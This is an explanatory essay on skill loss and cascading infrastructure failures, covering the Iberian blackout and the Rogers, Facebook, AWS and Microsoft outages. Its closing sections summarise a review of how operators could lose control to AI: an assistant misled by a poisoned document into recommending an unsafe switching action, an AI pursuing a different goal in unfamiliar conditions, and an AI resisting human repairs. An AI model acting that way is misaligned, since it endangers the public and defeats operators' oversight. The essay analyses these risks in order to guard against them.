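
The equations give even worse results than the simulations. If people delegate 80% of tasks indefinitely, skill settles below 1% at the standard settings. To keep it at 0.5, they would have to do about 54% of tasks themselves. The simulations may give better results because they run for a limited time or because they include an extra setting for scope. The 20% figure comes from one model and would be a poor basis for a hospital's rota.

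In the Polish study, doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, more than twice the share in the 20% rule, and their detection rate still fell. If the rate fell because the patients changed, the study is not evidence against practice. If it fell because the doctors had come to rely on the software, hours of practice alone may not be enough, and a hospital might also have to check how well they do without it.

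Bainbridge recommended some unassisted practice long before the model existed, and the case for it doesn't depend on these numbers. A hospital that kept separate records of assisted and unassisted work could tell whether the practice was enough, and could detect a decline in skill while experienced colleagues were still there to teach.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Skill matters most when automated systems stop without warning. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start properly to receive the correction. Technicians had to restart them one at a time and delete the faulty file by hand.

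The update that stopped the hospitals' computers was installed automatically. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself but had no say over updates of this kind, although a hospital could legally have removed the program at any time. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over them.

Jeffrey Tully, Christian Dameff and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured the effect on American hospitals in a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open. They scanned the parts of hospital networks that are visible from the internet for services that disappeared around the time of the update. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34%) lost at least one. They counted 1,098 lost services and identified 239 of them as directly related to patient care, such as access to health records. Most services returned within six hours, but about 8% took more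 than two days.

These numbers could be too high or too low. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks used its software, and that Microsoft's cloud service had a separate outage at about the same time. On the other hand, a scan from outside can't detect a crashed ward computer that isn't visible from the internet. The study also didn't measure harm to patients.

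Many hospitals fell back on paper records and handwritten orders. The scan could not measure how well these worked, and hospitals that stayed open did not necessarily treat patients as quickly or safely as usual. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, kept its emergency departments open but cancelled all non-urgent operations, procedures and appointments for the day. In effect, this reduced the workload to a level its backup procedures could handle. London's ambulance service could not do this on New Year's Day 2017, because it could not postpone emergency calls.

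### When sudden failure meets lost skill

The hospitals lost a service on 19 July, but their staff knew as much that evening as they had in the morning. Everyone could see that the service was gone, and technicians knew how to restore it. A decline in skill, by contrast, goes unnoticed while the machine makes up for it, just as a disconnected telecare alarm looks normal until someone presses the button.

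Gradual skill loss makes a sudden system failure more damaging. Suppose a hospital registers and treats 100 patients an hour with its computers and 60 on paper. A six-hour outage leaves 240 patients waiting. If the staff never practise and their speed on paper falls by 5% a year, they manage about 36 an hour after ten years. The same outage then leaves about 385 patients waiting, even though the computers are as reliable as before.

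In *The enrichment paradox*, occasional AI failures are good for people because they force them to practise. The simulated population ended with 2.7 times as much skill when AI was unavailable for a quarter of the time as when it was perfectly reliable. But the model doesn't include what happens to patients while the system is down. A planned session of working on paper gives staff the same kind of practice on a quiet day, and they can go back to the computers if they can't cope. This only prepares them for losing the computers, however. In a blackout, a hospital also has to keep its lights and ventilators running on generators.

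## The 2025 Iberian blackout and models of cascading failure

Mainland Spain and Portugal, where nearly 60 million people live, lost electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and hospitals had to switch to generators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first in which rising voltage brought the grid down. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find the technical causes. Its leaders came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report in March 2026 and left questions of liability to national authorities.

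### How rising voltage spread the failure

Grid operators have to match supply to demand and keep the voltage within limits. Spain's main lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Their voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises when equipment produces reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. Long lines produce reactive power when they carry little power. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), lines can be expected to carry little power on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand.

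The voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. After noon the grid began to oscillate, with power swinging across it every 1.6 seconds in one episode and every 4.8 seconds in another. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, switching on extra lines, reducing the flow between the two countries and fixing the amount of power on a direct-current link. The swings died down, but these measures also raised the voltage, which stayed within its permitted range. When the voltage was low during the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, and they had not reconnected them when the voltage climbed.

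The collapse took less than a minute and a half:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Output from Spain's large renewable plants fell by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnected (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected (928 MW) |
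| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stopped carrying power to France |

These times and amounts come from Gouverneur, a press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026).

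Overvoltage protection automatically disconnects a plant when the voltage gets high enough to threaten its equipment. But many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, which lowers voltage, so each one that disconnected pushed the voltage higher for the rest. Spain's prime minister said the country lost 15,000 MW, about 60% of demand, within five seconds, according to the German university FAU (2025).

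Whether a cascade like this continues depends on how close together the plants' disconnection voltages are. Suppose ten plants are set to disconnect at 436 kV, 438 kV, 440 kV and so on, and each loss raises the voltage by 3 kV. If the voltage reaches 436 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 439 kV. The second plant then disconnects, the voltage rises to 442 kV, and the process continues until all ten have disconnected. If the settings were 4 kV apart, the first loss would raise the voltage only to 439 kV, below the second plant's setting of 440 kV, and the cascade would stop.

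Spain had little room for error because it sometimes allowed its main lines to reach 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Some plants also disconnected earlier than they should have. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the transmission side was only 417.9 kV.

Spain and Portugal also had automatic defences that cut off customers when generation falls short, which normally brings demand back into line with supply. These defences could not stop the collapse on 28 April because the problem was excessive voltage, which tends to get worse when customers are cut off and the lines carry less power. Power Magazine adds that such schemes often disconnect solar panels along with the customers, which removes generation the grid needs.

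### What the operators could do

The operators had enough time to deal with the oscillations and did so. When the voltage began its final rise, they had about a minute before the first large disconnection and another 22 seconds before Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

The shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to connect each one manually, which took time. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. The other 42% worked, but staff could not connect it quickly enough.

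The operators also lacked a real-time view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and the amount generators were absorbing or producing. They had even less information about rooftop solar, because the local distribution companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW.

People had more influence over the outcome hours or years before the blackout. A generating unit in Andalusia that was due to run on 28 April became unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, assessed the risks and decided it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. Other people had chosen the plants' protection settings and written the voltage rules long before.

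Better software might have warned the operators. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) presents a method that simulates possible events, such as the loss of one plant, and calculates whether the resulting voltage would disconnect other plants before the controls could respond. In tests on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the period it examined. But it needs an accurate model of the network and its protection settings, and these data were hard to get in Spain. Even the expert panel could not explain some of the disconnections, because several owners said they had no fault records.

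### Automation, rules and equipment

The blackout involved several kinds of failure, and only some of them were failures of automation:

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What the panel recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Some plants disconnected too early | Automation with unsuitable settings | Check the settings |
| Automatic defences could not handle fast voltage rises | Automation designed for a different problem | Update the defence plans |
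| Staff had to connect reactors manually | Too little automation | Control the reactors automatically |
| Most renewable plants did not respond to voltage | Rules | Make plants control voltage wherever possible |
| Spain allowed up to 435 kV | Rules | Keep to the European limit of 420 kV |
| Some conventional plants gave too little voltage support | Equipment performance and weak enforcement | Use incentives and penalties |

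Spain's rules required renewable plants to keep a fixed ratio between the power they generated and the reactive power they absorbed. A solar plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 MW absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. UKERC points out that renewable plants can control voltage, but the rules did not require them to. Red Eléctrica had noticed the problem and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

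Conventional power stations had to help control the voltage, but at critical moments some provided less than 75% of the reactive power the operator had asked for. They faced no financial penalty for falling short.

Spanish institutions still disagree about who was to blame. The regulator, CNMC (2026), argued that adequate rules and tools existed at the time. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that Marina Serrano, president of the large electricity companies' association, blamed Red Eléctrica. She said it had run the grid with less synchronous generation than on any other day that year and had failed to correct a known weakness in voltage control.

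Synchronous generators are large machines that spin in time with the grid. Their spinning mass gives the grid inertia, which slows changes in frequency, and they can also control voltage. The panel found that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, so Serrano's complaint is stronger if it concerns voltage than if it concerns inertia. But some of the conventional plants already running had not done what the operator asked, so more plants of this kind would have helped only if they had performed better.

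People had chosen the settings and could change them, so the blackout does not resemble a case of people losing the ability to direct a machine. But the panel recommended more automatic control, because a person cannot stop a collapse that takes 22 seconds. Following this advice should make the grid less fragile and more dependent on automation, and practicing manual control could not provide a fallback for those seconds.

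### Telephones, hospitals and deaths

In Portugal, people found it very hard to reach the emergency number, 112, from landlines. Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025), citing the communications regulator, reported that emergency calls still got through wherever at least one mobile network was working. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, found that substantial back-up power greatly reduced the disruption for one Portuguese mobile operator, while another with limited back-up suffered a widespread collapse. Both operators lost the same electricity supply, so their back-up power probably explains much of the difference.

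Hospitals had to plan without knowing how long the blackout would last. According to the timeline in *When the lights went out*, an article on Portugal's health service, the authorities learned after 31 minutes that it might last up to 24 hours. A hospital with fuel for 12 hours would have got through a ten-hour blackout, but its managers would have had to decide at lunchtime whether to start saving fuel.

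*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* gives seven confirmed deaths in Spain and one in Portugal, and lists ways a blackout can kill people, such as carbon monoxide from a generator in a badly ventilated room. The total may have been higher. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 147 more people than expected died in Spain over three days, an increase of 4.2%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so there may have been no increase. The evidence was stronger for people aged 65 to 84, with 94 extra deaths (63 to 125), but the surveillance system does not show causes of death.

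### Why coupled networks can collapse abruptly

Telephones need electricity, and a power grid needs communications to coordinate its equipment. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models what can happen when two networks depend on each other. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2010.

In one interpretation of the model, the first network consists of power stations and the second of the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs that station for electricity. A station or computer also fails if it loses its connection to the main group in its own network. If a few stations fail at the start, their computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main group. The stations that relied on those computers then fail, and so on.

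Let k be the average number of links each station or computer has within its own network, and p the share that survives the initial failure. P is the share still working when the cascade ends. If the links are random and the network is very large, a single network obeys

P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

A station is still working at the end if it survives the initial failure, with probability p, and at least one of its links leads to the working group. The term exp(−kP) is the chance that none of them does. In a coupled pair, the station and its computer both need such a link, so the second factor appears twice:

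P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

Solving these equations for k = 4 gives:

| Share that survives the initial failure | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as p falls and disappears when p reaches 1/k, or 25%. The coupled pair collapses when p falls below 2.4554/k, or about 61%. At that threshold, 1.2564/k, or 31%, of the pair is still working, and a slightly larger initial failure destroys all of it.

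The collapse is abrupt because a small working group cannot sustain itself in two networks at once. When P is small, 1 − exp(−kP) is close to kP. For a single network, the right-hand side is then about pkP, so even a tiny group can survive if pk is greater than 1. For a coupled pair, it is about pk²P², which shrinks much faster than P. With k = 4 and no initial failure, a working group of 1% could support only about 0.15%, which would support even less. The pair therefore has either a large working group or none. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between a continuous decline in isolated networks and a sudden collapse in interdependent ones.

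A cascade in this model can also seem to be dying out before it destroys everything. Suppose 60% of the pair survives the initial failure, just below the threshold. Calculated one stage at a time, the working share falls to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36%, and the eighth stage removes less than 1.5% of the original network. The losses then grow again, and the fifteenth stage destroys the last 11%.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few members of a network with very many links, can make coupled networks more vulnerable to random failures. A single network with hubs usually survives random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. In a coupled pair, though, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner. For example, a telephone exchange that serves a whole city might get its electricity from a minor substation at the end of one line.

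Back-up power weakens the coupling, since a mobile mast with a battery keeps working for a while after its substation fails. Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed in another 2010 paper that the collapse becomes gradual if enough members of each network can work without a partner in the other.

### Objections to the model

Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack argued in 2010 that a map of a power grid's connections leaves out the physics of electricity. Using data from the eastern United States, they compared measures of damage based on such maps with the blackouts simulated by a model that calculated power flows. The two were only loosely related, so the maps could mislead people about which parts of the grid were most vulnerable.

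Electric current divides among the available paths according to their electrical properties. Suppose three identical lines carry 40 units each to a city, and each can carry 50. If one fails, the other two have to carry 60 each, so they overload and disconnect as well. A map of the connections would make the city look safe after the first failure, because two lines still reach it.

The Iberian collapse supports this objection. The plants in Badajoz disconnected because of the voltage, which the coupled-network model does not include, while their connections to the grid were still intact. The cascade also did not pass back and forth between electricity and communications. The grid operators' own communications kept working, while voice systems failed at some distribution companies and power stations after the blackout had begun. These failures slowed the restart, so the mutual dependence in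 the model affected the recovery more than the collapse.

Mert Korkali and colleagues, including Hines, raised a different objection in 2017. Buldyrev's model counts only the harm from connecting two networks, but operators connect a grid to a communications network because it helps them control the grid. When Korkali's team included this benefit, closer coupling reduced the grid's vulnerability in all but the most extreme case they tested.

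Which effect is larger depends on how often communications fail when operators need them. In an invented example, a disturbance has a 10% chance of becoming a blackout on a grid without central control. Central control reduces this to 2% while its communications work, but raises it to 30% if they fail. If u is the chance that they fail during a disturbance, the risk is

2% × (1 − u) + 30% × u,

which equals 10% when u is about 29%. Below that, connecting the networks makes the grid safer. A system that works 99% of the time could still be above 29% if most of its failures happened during power disturbances, so an average reliability figure would not settle the question.

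The panel similarly recommends that grid operators have more real-time data and automatic control, and that they and the main generators have at least 24 hours of voice communications that do not rely on public networks.

### Longer blackouts in Germany and Britain

Two well-known scenarios describe blackouts that last much longer than the one in Spain and Portugal. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, which advises Germany's parliament, published one in 2011. It assumed that several German states would lose their electricity for at least two weeks, and worked out what would happen to the services that people need:

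| | German scenario | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Landlines | Many fail immediately | Emergency calls severely restricted in Portugal |
| Mobile networks | Overloaded within minutes, then fail as back-up power runs out | Results varied widely between operators |
| Hospitals | Limited work on emergency power within the first 24 hours | Generators carried them through most of a day |
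| Healthcare after a week | Close to complete breakdown | Power had returned days earlier |

The Iberian record broadly agrees with the German timetable for telephones. It provides almost no evidence on the most alarming part, the breakdown of healthcare within a week, because nearly all customers had their power back in under 19 hours, less than 6% of the two weeks in the German scenario.

The two-week duration was also an assumption. The German office was investigating the effects of a long blackout, and did not show that engineers would need two weeks to restore the supply. Its timetable is useful to a hospital deciding how much fuel to store.

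In 2016, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which attackers plant hidden devices in at least 65 electricity substations in the south and east of England and use them to cause repeated blackouts. The centre estimated that Britain would lose between £49 billion and £442 billion of economic output over five years. The range is wide mainly because the versions of the scenario differ in how many substations the attackers reach and how long the disruption lasts.

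Spain's main employers' federation estimated soon after the 2025 blackout that it had cost about €1.6 billion. That estimate is not directly comparable with the British figures in the Cambridge scenario, which cover five years and include effects on trade and investment. But recovery is also harder in the scenario. Spanish engineers could reconnect an area once they had a stable supply, whereas engineers in the scenario must first find the attackers' devices, or the attackers can cut the power again.

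### Restarting the grid

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, engineers therefore use a procedure called a black start:

1. They start a few stations that can run without outside power, often hydroelectric ones.
2. Each station supplies a small separate area, or island. Engineers reconnect customers in blocks, so that demand never gets far ahead of supply.
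3. They bring neighbouring islands into step with one another and join them.
4. The joined islands provide electricity to start the remaining stations.

A live line from another country can replace the first step. Spain began with power from France and Morocco, then also used black starts. Portugal began with black starts at two power stations and later received help through Spain.

| Time | Hours since the blackout | Progress |
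|---|---|---|
| 15:30 | 3 | Eight black-start islands running in Spain |
| 18:36 | 6 | Portugal reconnected to the European grid through Spain |
| 22:55 | 10½ | Spain had restored 55% of its supply |
| 00:22 | 12 | Portugal's transmission grid restored |
| 04:00 | 15½ | Spain's transmission grid restored |
| 07:00 | 18½ | 99.95% of Spanish demand restored |

Power Peak Digest gives the number of islands, and *Blackout in Spain*, an analysis of emergency medical services, gives the figure for 22:55. The last figure is from Red Eléctrica (2025).

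Many attempts to build up separate local supplies, known as islands, failed. Power Magazine lists six areas of Spain, including Galicia and Andalusia, where engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas instead. Some stations that were supposed to start independently had trouble doing so. Solar panels also made islands unstable, because engineers could neither see nor control many of them. An island fails if generation suddenly exceeds demand.

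The grid was therefore extremely fragile, but the failure was reversible within a day. Automatic protection contributed to both. It spread the blackout by disconnecting plants, which it does to keep high voltage from damaging equipment. If the plants had stayed connected and their transformers had burned out, replacing the transformers might have taken months.

A quick restart also depends on people who know what to do, so skill loss matters in a control room as it does in a hospital. The people who restored power in Spain and Portugal had restart plans and some ability to improvise when those plans failed.

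Their success is weaker evidence about a continent-wide blackout. France and Morocco still had electricity on 28 April, and Spain used it from the beginning. Without power from a neighbour, Spain would have had to rely on its own black starts, several of which failed.

In October 2026, the CNMC, Spain's competition regulator, warned that the country had never fully tested its process for restoring power (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). It wanted Red Eléctrica to exercise more control over the power stations that would restart the grid. A country cannot cause a national blackout to practise recovering from one, in the way that London's ambulance service could try its paper system on a quiet night. The expert panel recommended realistic tests of individual stations and small electrical islands at least every three years, and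 joint training for the companies that would have to restart the grid.

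## Network outages that shut engineers out of their own systems

On 8 July 2022, a single change to the network settings at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, cut off more than 12 million customers and prevented the company's engineers from reaching the equipment they had to repair. The outage lasted about 26 hours. The engineers were worse off than grid operators in Spain and Portugal during the 2025 blackout, who could still talk to one another.

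For hours, Rogers had no effective control over its routers, the machines that direct data around a network. It still had the legal right to change them, but its engineers couldn't reach them remotely and didn't know which ones to change.

The fullest account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC. It relies mainly on written answers from Rogers and meetings with its staff, and many details are blacked out in the published version.

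### The deleted filter

Rogers was upgrading its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line data, in seven phases. At 4:43 a.m., during the sixth phase, staff tidying up the distribution routers' settings deleted a filter that limited how much routing information (lists of the paths data can take) those routers sent to the core. The core routers then received more than their memory could hold. They began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 they had all stopped processing traffic.

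A cap on the amount of routing information each core router would accept could have prevented the crash. Such caps were standard practice because other companies had made similar mistakes, but Rogers had not set one.

Rogers's procedure for approving changes also failed. The company first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk algorithm lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded, and rated the sixth as low risk. Staff could therefore make the change without a laboratory test, extra scrutiny or senior approval. The five earlier successes were poor evidence that the sixth phase was safe, because it was the first to remove this filter.

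### A circle of dependence

Engineers monitor and repair routers through a management network. At Rogers, the management network ran over the core, which created a circle:

**core network → management network → engineers' access → repairs → core network**

Each arrow means "makes possible". The circle does no harm while the core works, so it is easy to overlook. Once the core fails, engineers need a working core to repair it.

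Staff took just over two hours to reach Rogers' network operations centre, which had no backup connection through another company. Most employees used Rogers for their own phones and internet, so managers had trouble assembling a team. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company was sending other operators' SIM cards to remote sites so that its staff could talk to one another.

At first, the engineers could not read the error logs on the failed routers. They had also made several changes that night, and they initially concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, instead of the distribution routers that were flooding them. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Xona Partners blame both the lack of access and the number of changes, but do not say how much each added to the delay. Better access would have given the engineers the logs sooner, but they would still have had to work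 out which change to reverse.

Restoring service took about 12 more hours. Rogers reconnected customers gradually because millions of phones registering at once could have overloaded the network again. The company had learned this from an outage in April 2021.

### Emergency calls

A large proportion of Rogers customers could not call 911 during the outage. Rogers' core network was down, but its radio masts still worked, so most phones stayed connected to them instead of looking for another company's network. If the masts had failed too, more emergency calls might have gone through on other networks.

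Some 911 calls got through on the older 2G and 3G networks when Rogers' core network briefly recovered, and some newer phones switched to another company's network automatically. The review redacts the share of calls that succeeded. Other customers might have reached 911 by removing their SIM cards, which can make a phone use any available network, but Rogers did not tell them this.

Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 911 network. Pelmorex, which distributes public emergency alerts, contacted Rogers after noticing the disruption and seeing news reports. Until the network recovered, no alert could reach a phone that relied on Rogers.

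### Facebook's outage in 2021

Facebook's engineers had faced the same circular problem nine months earlier. On 4 October 2021, they ran a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command accidentally disconnected the whole backbone, according to a company explanation quoted in a post on the mailing list of the network operators' group NANOG (2021).

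The data centres then automatically stopped advertising the routes to Facebook's domain name system (DNS) servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. The servers still worked, but nobody could reach them. Facebook (2021) reported that the loss of DNS also broke many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate, and that both their normal access and their "out-of-band" access, a separate route for emergencies, were down.

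Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. Engadget quotes the company's explanation that the routers were hard to modify even in person. The outage lasted about five and a half hours, going by the times in Plushcap's summary of an analysis by the network company Cloudflare. BTW Media points out that the detailed account of the cause comes from Facebook, not from an independent investigation.

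### Amazon's empty address record

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage that began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the failure to two automated processes that left DynamoDB without a network address in northern Virginia.

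One program regularly writes a plan listing the addresses that computers should use to reach the database. Three copies of a second program put these plans into effect, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. On 19 October, they interfered with one another:

1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
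3. The first copy finally applied its plan, which was now out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan, which removed every address from the record.

The deletion also prevented all three copies from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system manually. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes. They had to get some of their internal tools working before they could go further, and restored the record after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

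The outage continued for almost 12 more hours. The system that manages Amazon's rental servers had such a backlog that each task expired before it finished. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted the machines selectively. Later, automatic health checks began removing healthy equipment from service. Amazon's monitoring detected this at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36.

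Callers to businesses using Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones, error messages or silence. The messaging service Signal failed for hours, as did Amazon's video and music streaming, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

Servers that customers had already started kept running, but for about an hour and a half many customers could not sign in to the web page they use to manage those servers. Customers also could not open a support case for nearly three hours. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but a faulty response from another system blocked legitimate users.

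Amazon disabled the two address programs worldwide until it could correct the fault. It calls this automation crucial, so it presumably had another way to update the records while they were off. This is good evidence that the supplier had effective control. Its customers could only wait, or use copies of their data in other regions if they had arranged them.

### Microsoft's outage in 2026

The closest comparison in 2026 is the failure of Microsoft 365, which includes email and Teams, on 12 and 13 November. Microsoft published its full technical report on 20 November. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* traces the failure to a defect that Microsoft introduced in July and that appeared only when traffic was heavy and capacity was reduced. As some servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to others and overloaded those too. At the worst point,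 more than 80% of these servers were affected.

ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they mostly used machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem was worse on machines with more. Engineers had to disconnect servers in batches, then correct and restart them. Email was down for almost 24 hours. In Britain, the outage disrupted hundreds of hospitals, surgeries and community health services, and hospitals cancelled some operations, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

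According to press accounts of the report, the engineers lacked a shared picture of what was happening because the information was scattered across several systems. The accounts do not describe engineers losing access to their servers. The engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats on Teams, which the outage had also disrupted. Teams recovered sooner than email because Microsoft could move it to another gateway.

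On 13 November, new routers flooded the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network with connection attempts, causing a failure more like the one at Rogers. The FAA stopped flights from taking off for more than four hours, but technicians could still block the two sites responsible. The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) reports that the investigation was continuing.

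| | Facebook, 2021 | Rogers, 2022 | Amazon, 2025 | Microsoft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What started it | A maintenance command | A deleted filter | Two automated processes out of step | A hidden defect under heavy load |
| What engineers lacked | Normal and emergency access, many tools | Remote access, error logs, telephones | Some internal tools | A shared picture of the failure |
| Approximate duration | 5½ hours | 26 hours | 14½ hours | 24 hours |

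### A separate way in

Engineers can break the circle with a route to the routers that does not use the core:

**another company's network → engineers' access → repairs → core network**

Rogers has since built a separate management network and connected its operations centre and other important sites through other carriers. It has given everyone on its incident teams SIM cards from other carriers and limited how much routing information its routers accept. A new risk algorithm would have rated the change that caused the outage as high risk.

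Rogers also planned to spend C$261 million on separate cores for mobile and fixed-line customers, so that one failure would not disconnect both. In *Telecom*, a letter to the company, the CRTC wrote that Rogers had confirmed carrying out all the measures. Rogers still had to report by July 2025 on whether they were working and on its progress in separating the cores.

The benefit of a separate route depends on how much of an outage engineers spend trying to get in. The times in this example are illustrative:

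| Stage | Without a separate route | With a separate route |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the team | 2 hours | ½ hour |
| Reach the failed equipment | 4 hours | ½ hour |
| Find the cause | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Correct it | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Reconnect customers gradually | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Total | 20 hours | 11 hours |

The separate route saves nine hours but does not speed up the last two stages. It would have helped Amazon much less than Rogers, because most of Amazon's outage happened after engineers had found and corrected the original fault.

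An unused route can also break without anyone noticing. Suppose it has a 2% chance of breaking each month, and staff discover the fault only when they test it. With monthly tests and prompt repairs, the route is broken about 1% of the time. With yearly tests, the figure is about 11%. If nobody tests it for five years, the chance that it is broken by then is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. In the example, the average outage would last about 11 hours with monthly tests but more than 17 hours after five years without a test.

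Engineers also have to run the test with the main network switched off or isolated. A supposedly separate route may still depend on that network to look up an address or check a password, and this would go unnoticed while the network was working. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list wondered whether the loss of DNS had disabled Facebook's emergency route in this way.

The emergency drills Rogers held before July 2022 had not revealed that its operations centre had no backup connection or that staff would be unable to telephone one another. After the outage, Rogers held "tabletop" drills, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency. Participants in such drills can only discuss the dependencies they know about. Xona Partners recommended more realistic drills.

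Emergency calls also need testing. Rogers now has agreements that could let its customers use other companies' networks during an outage, but a test should reproduce the difficult case of 2022, when its masts were working but its core network was down. It is also unclear whether the other networks could absorb more than ten million extra customers.

### Who has control when AI helps to run the network

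Telecommunications companies already use some AI to configure equipment, manage traffic and look for faults. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its November outage, but it plans to have AI agents help its engineers analyse data on the health of its systems.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on the security of frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose systems, in critical infrastructure. They describe four ways that people could lose effective control during an incident:

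- Operators trust the AI too much and fail to question a bad recommendation.
- The AI pursues the goal it was given in a way that defeats the operators' purpose.
- An AI that behaved well under normal conditions pursues a different goal under unfamiliar ones.
- The AI acts faster than people can check or stop it.

In the main example, an attacker targets a power grid by corrupting a document that an AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator with little time accepts it. Other tools reuse the same false information, which makes the error harder to contain.

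The example is hypothetical. Thapa and colleagues kept 226 sources and classified 40 as relevant to control, but they warn that these counts measure how much researchers have published, not how often incidents happen. Many of the sources describe experiments, possible attacks or the working conditions of infrastructure companies. The review gives good reasons to expect problems, but it does not establish who has held control in real incidents involving frontier AI or how often people have lost control.

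The outages provide firmer evidence about simpler automation already in use. Rogers' risk algorithm removed a human check, and nobody restored it. Amazon's health checks took working equipment out of service, and engineers took 2 hours and 44 minutes after the first warning to stop this. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring this kind of interval, from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, because an early warning has little value if nobody can act on it.

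They also recommend "bounded deployment" for dangerous or irreversible actions. For example, an AI assistant might read the error logs and suggest which change to reverse, while an engineer decides whether to do it and can undo the result. This would have suited the Rogers outage, where engineers had several changes to choose from. But an assistant that reached the logs through the core would have lost access just as the engineers did, so it would also need the separate route.

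An assistant hosted by another company also depends on the systems that company relies on. IBTimes Australia reported that Microsoft's outage disrupted both Anthropic and OpenAI, though that does not mean their models stopped working.

### Why control returned

Nobody was trying to prevent the repairs in any of these outages, but the engineers could not always be sure of that at the time. About an hour after Rogers' network failed, its chief technology officer warned two rival companies of possible cyberattacks. When Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025, engineers suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). This happened because an automated process was sending out good and bad versions of a file in turn.

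An opponent could have reversed the repairs or blocked the separate route as well, so these cases provide little evidence about whether people could regain control from an attacker or from an AI system that resisted them. Each extra route also gives attackers another way in, and the security measures that delayed Facebook's engineers were there to keep intruders out.

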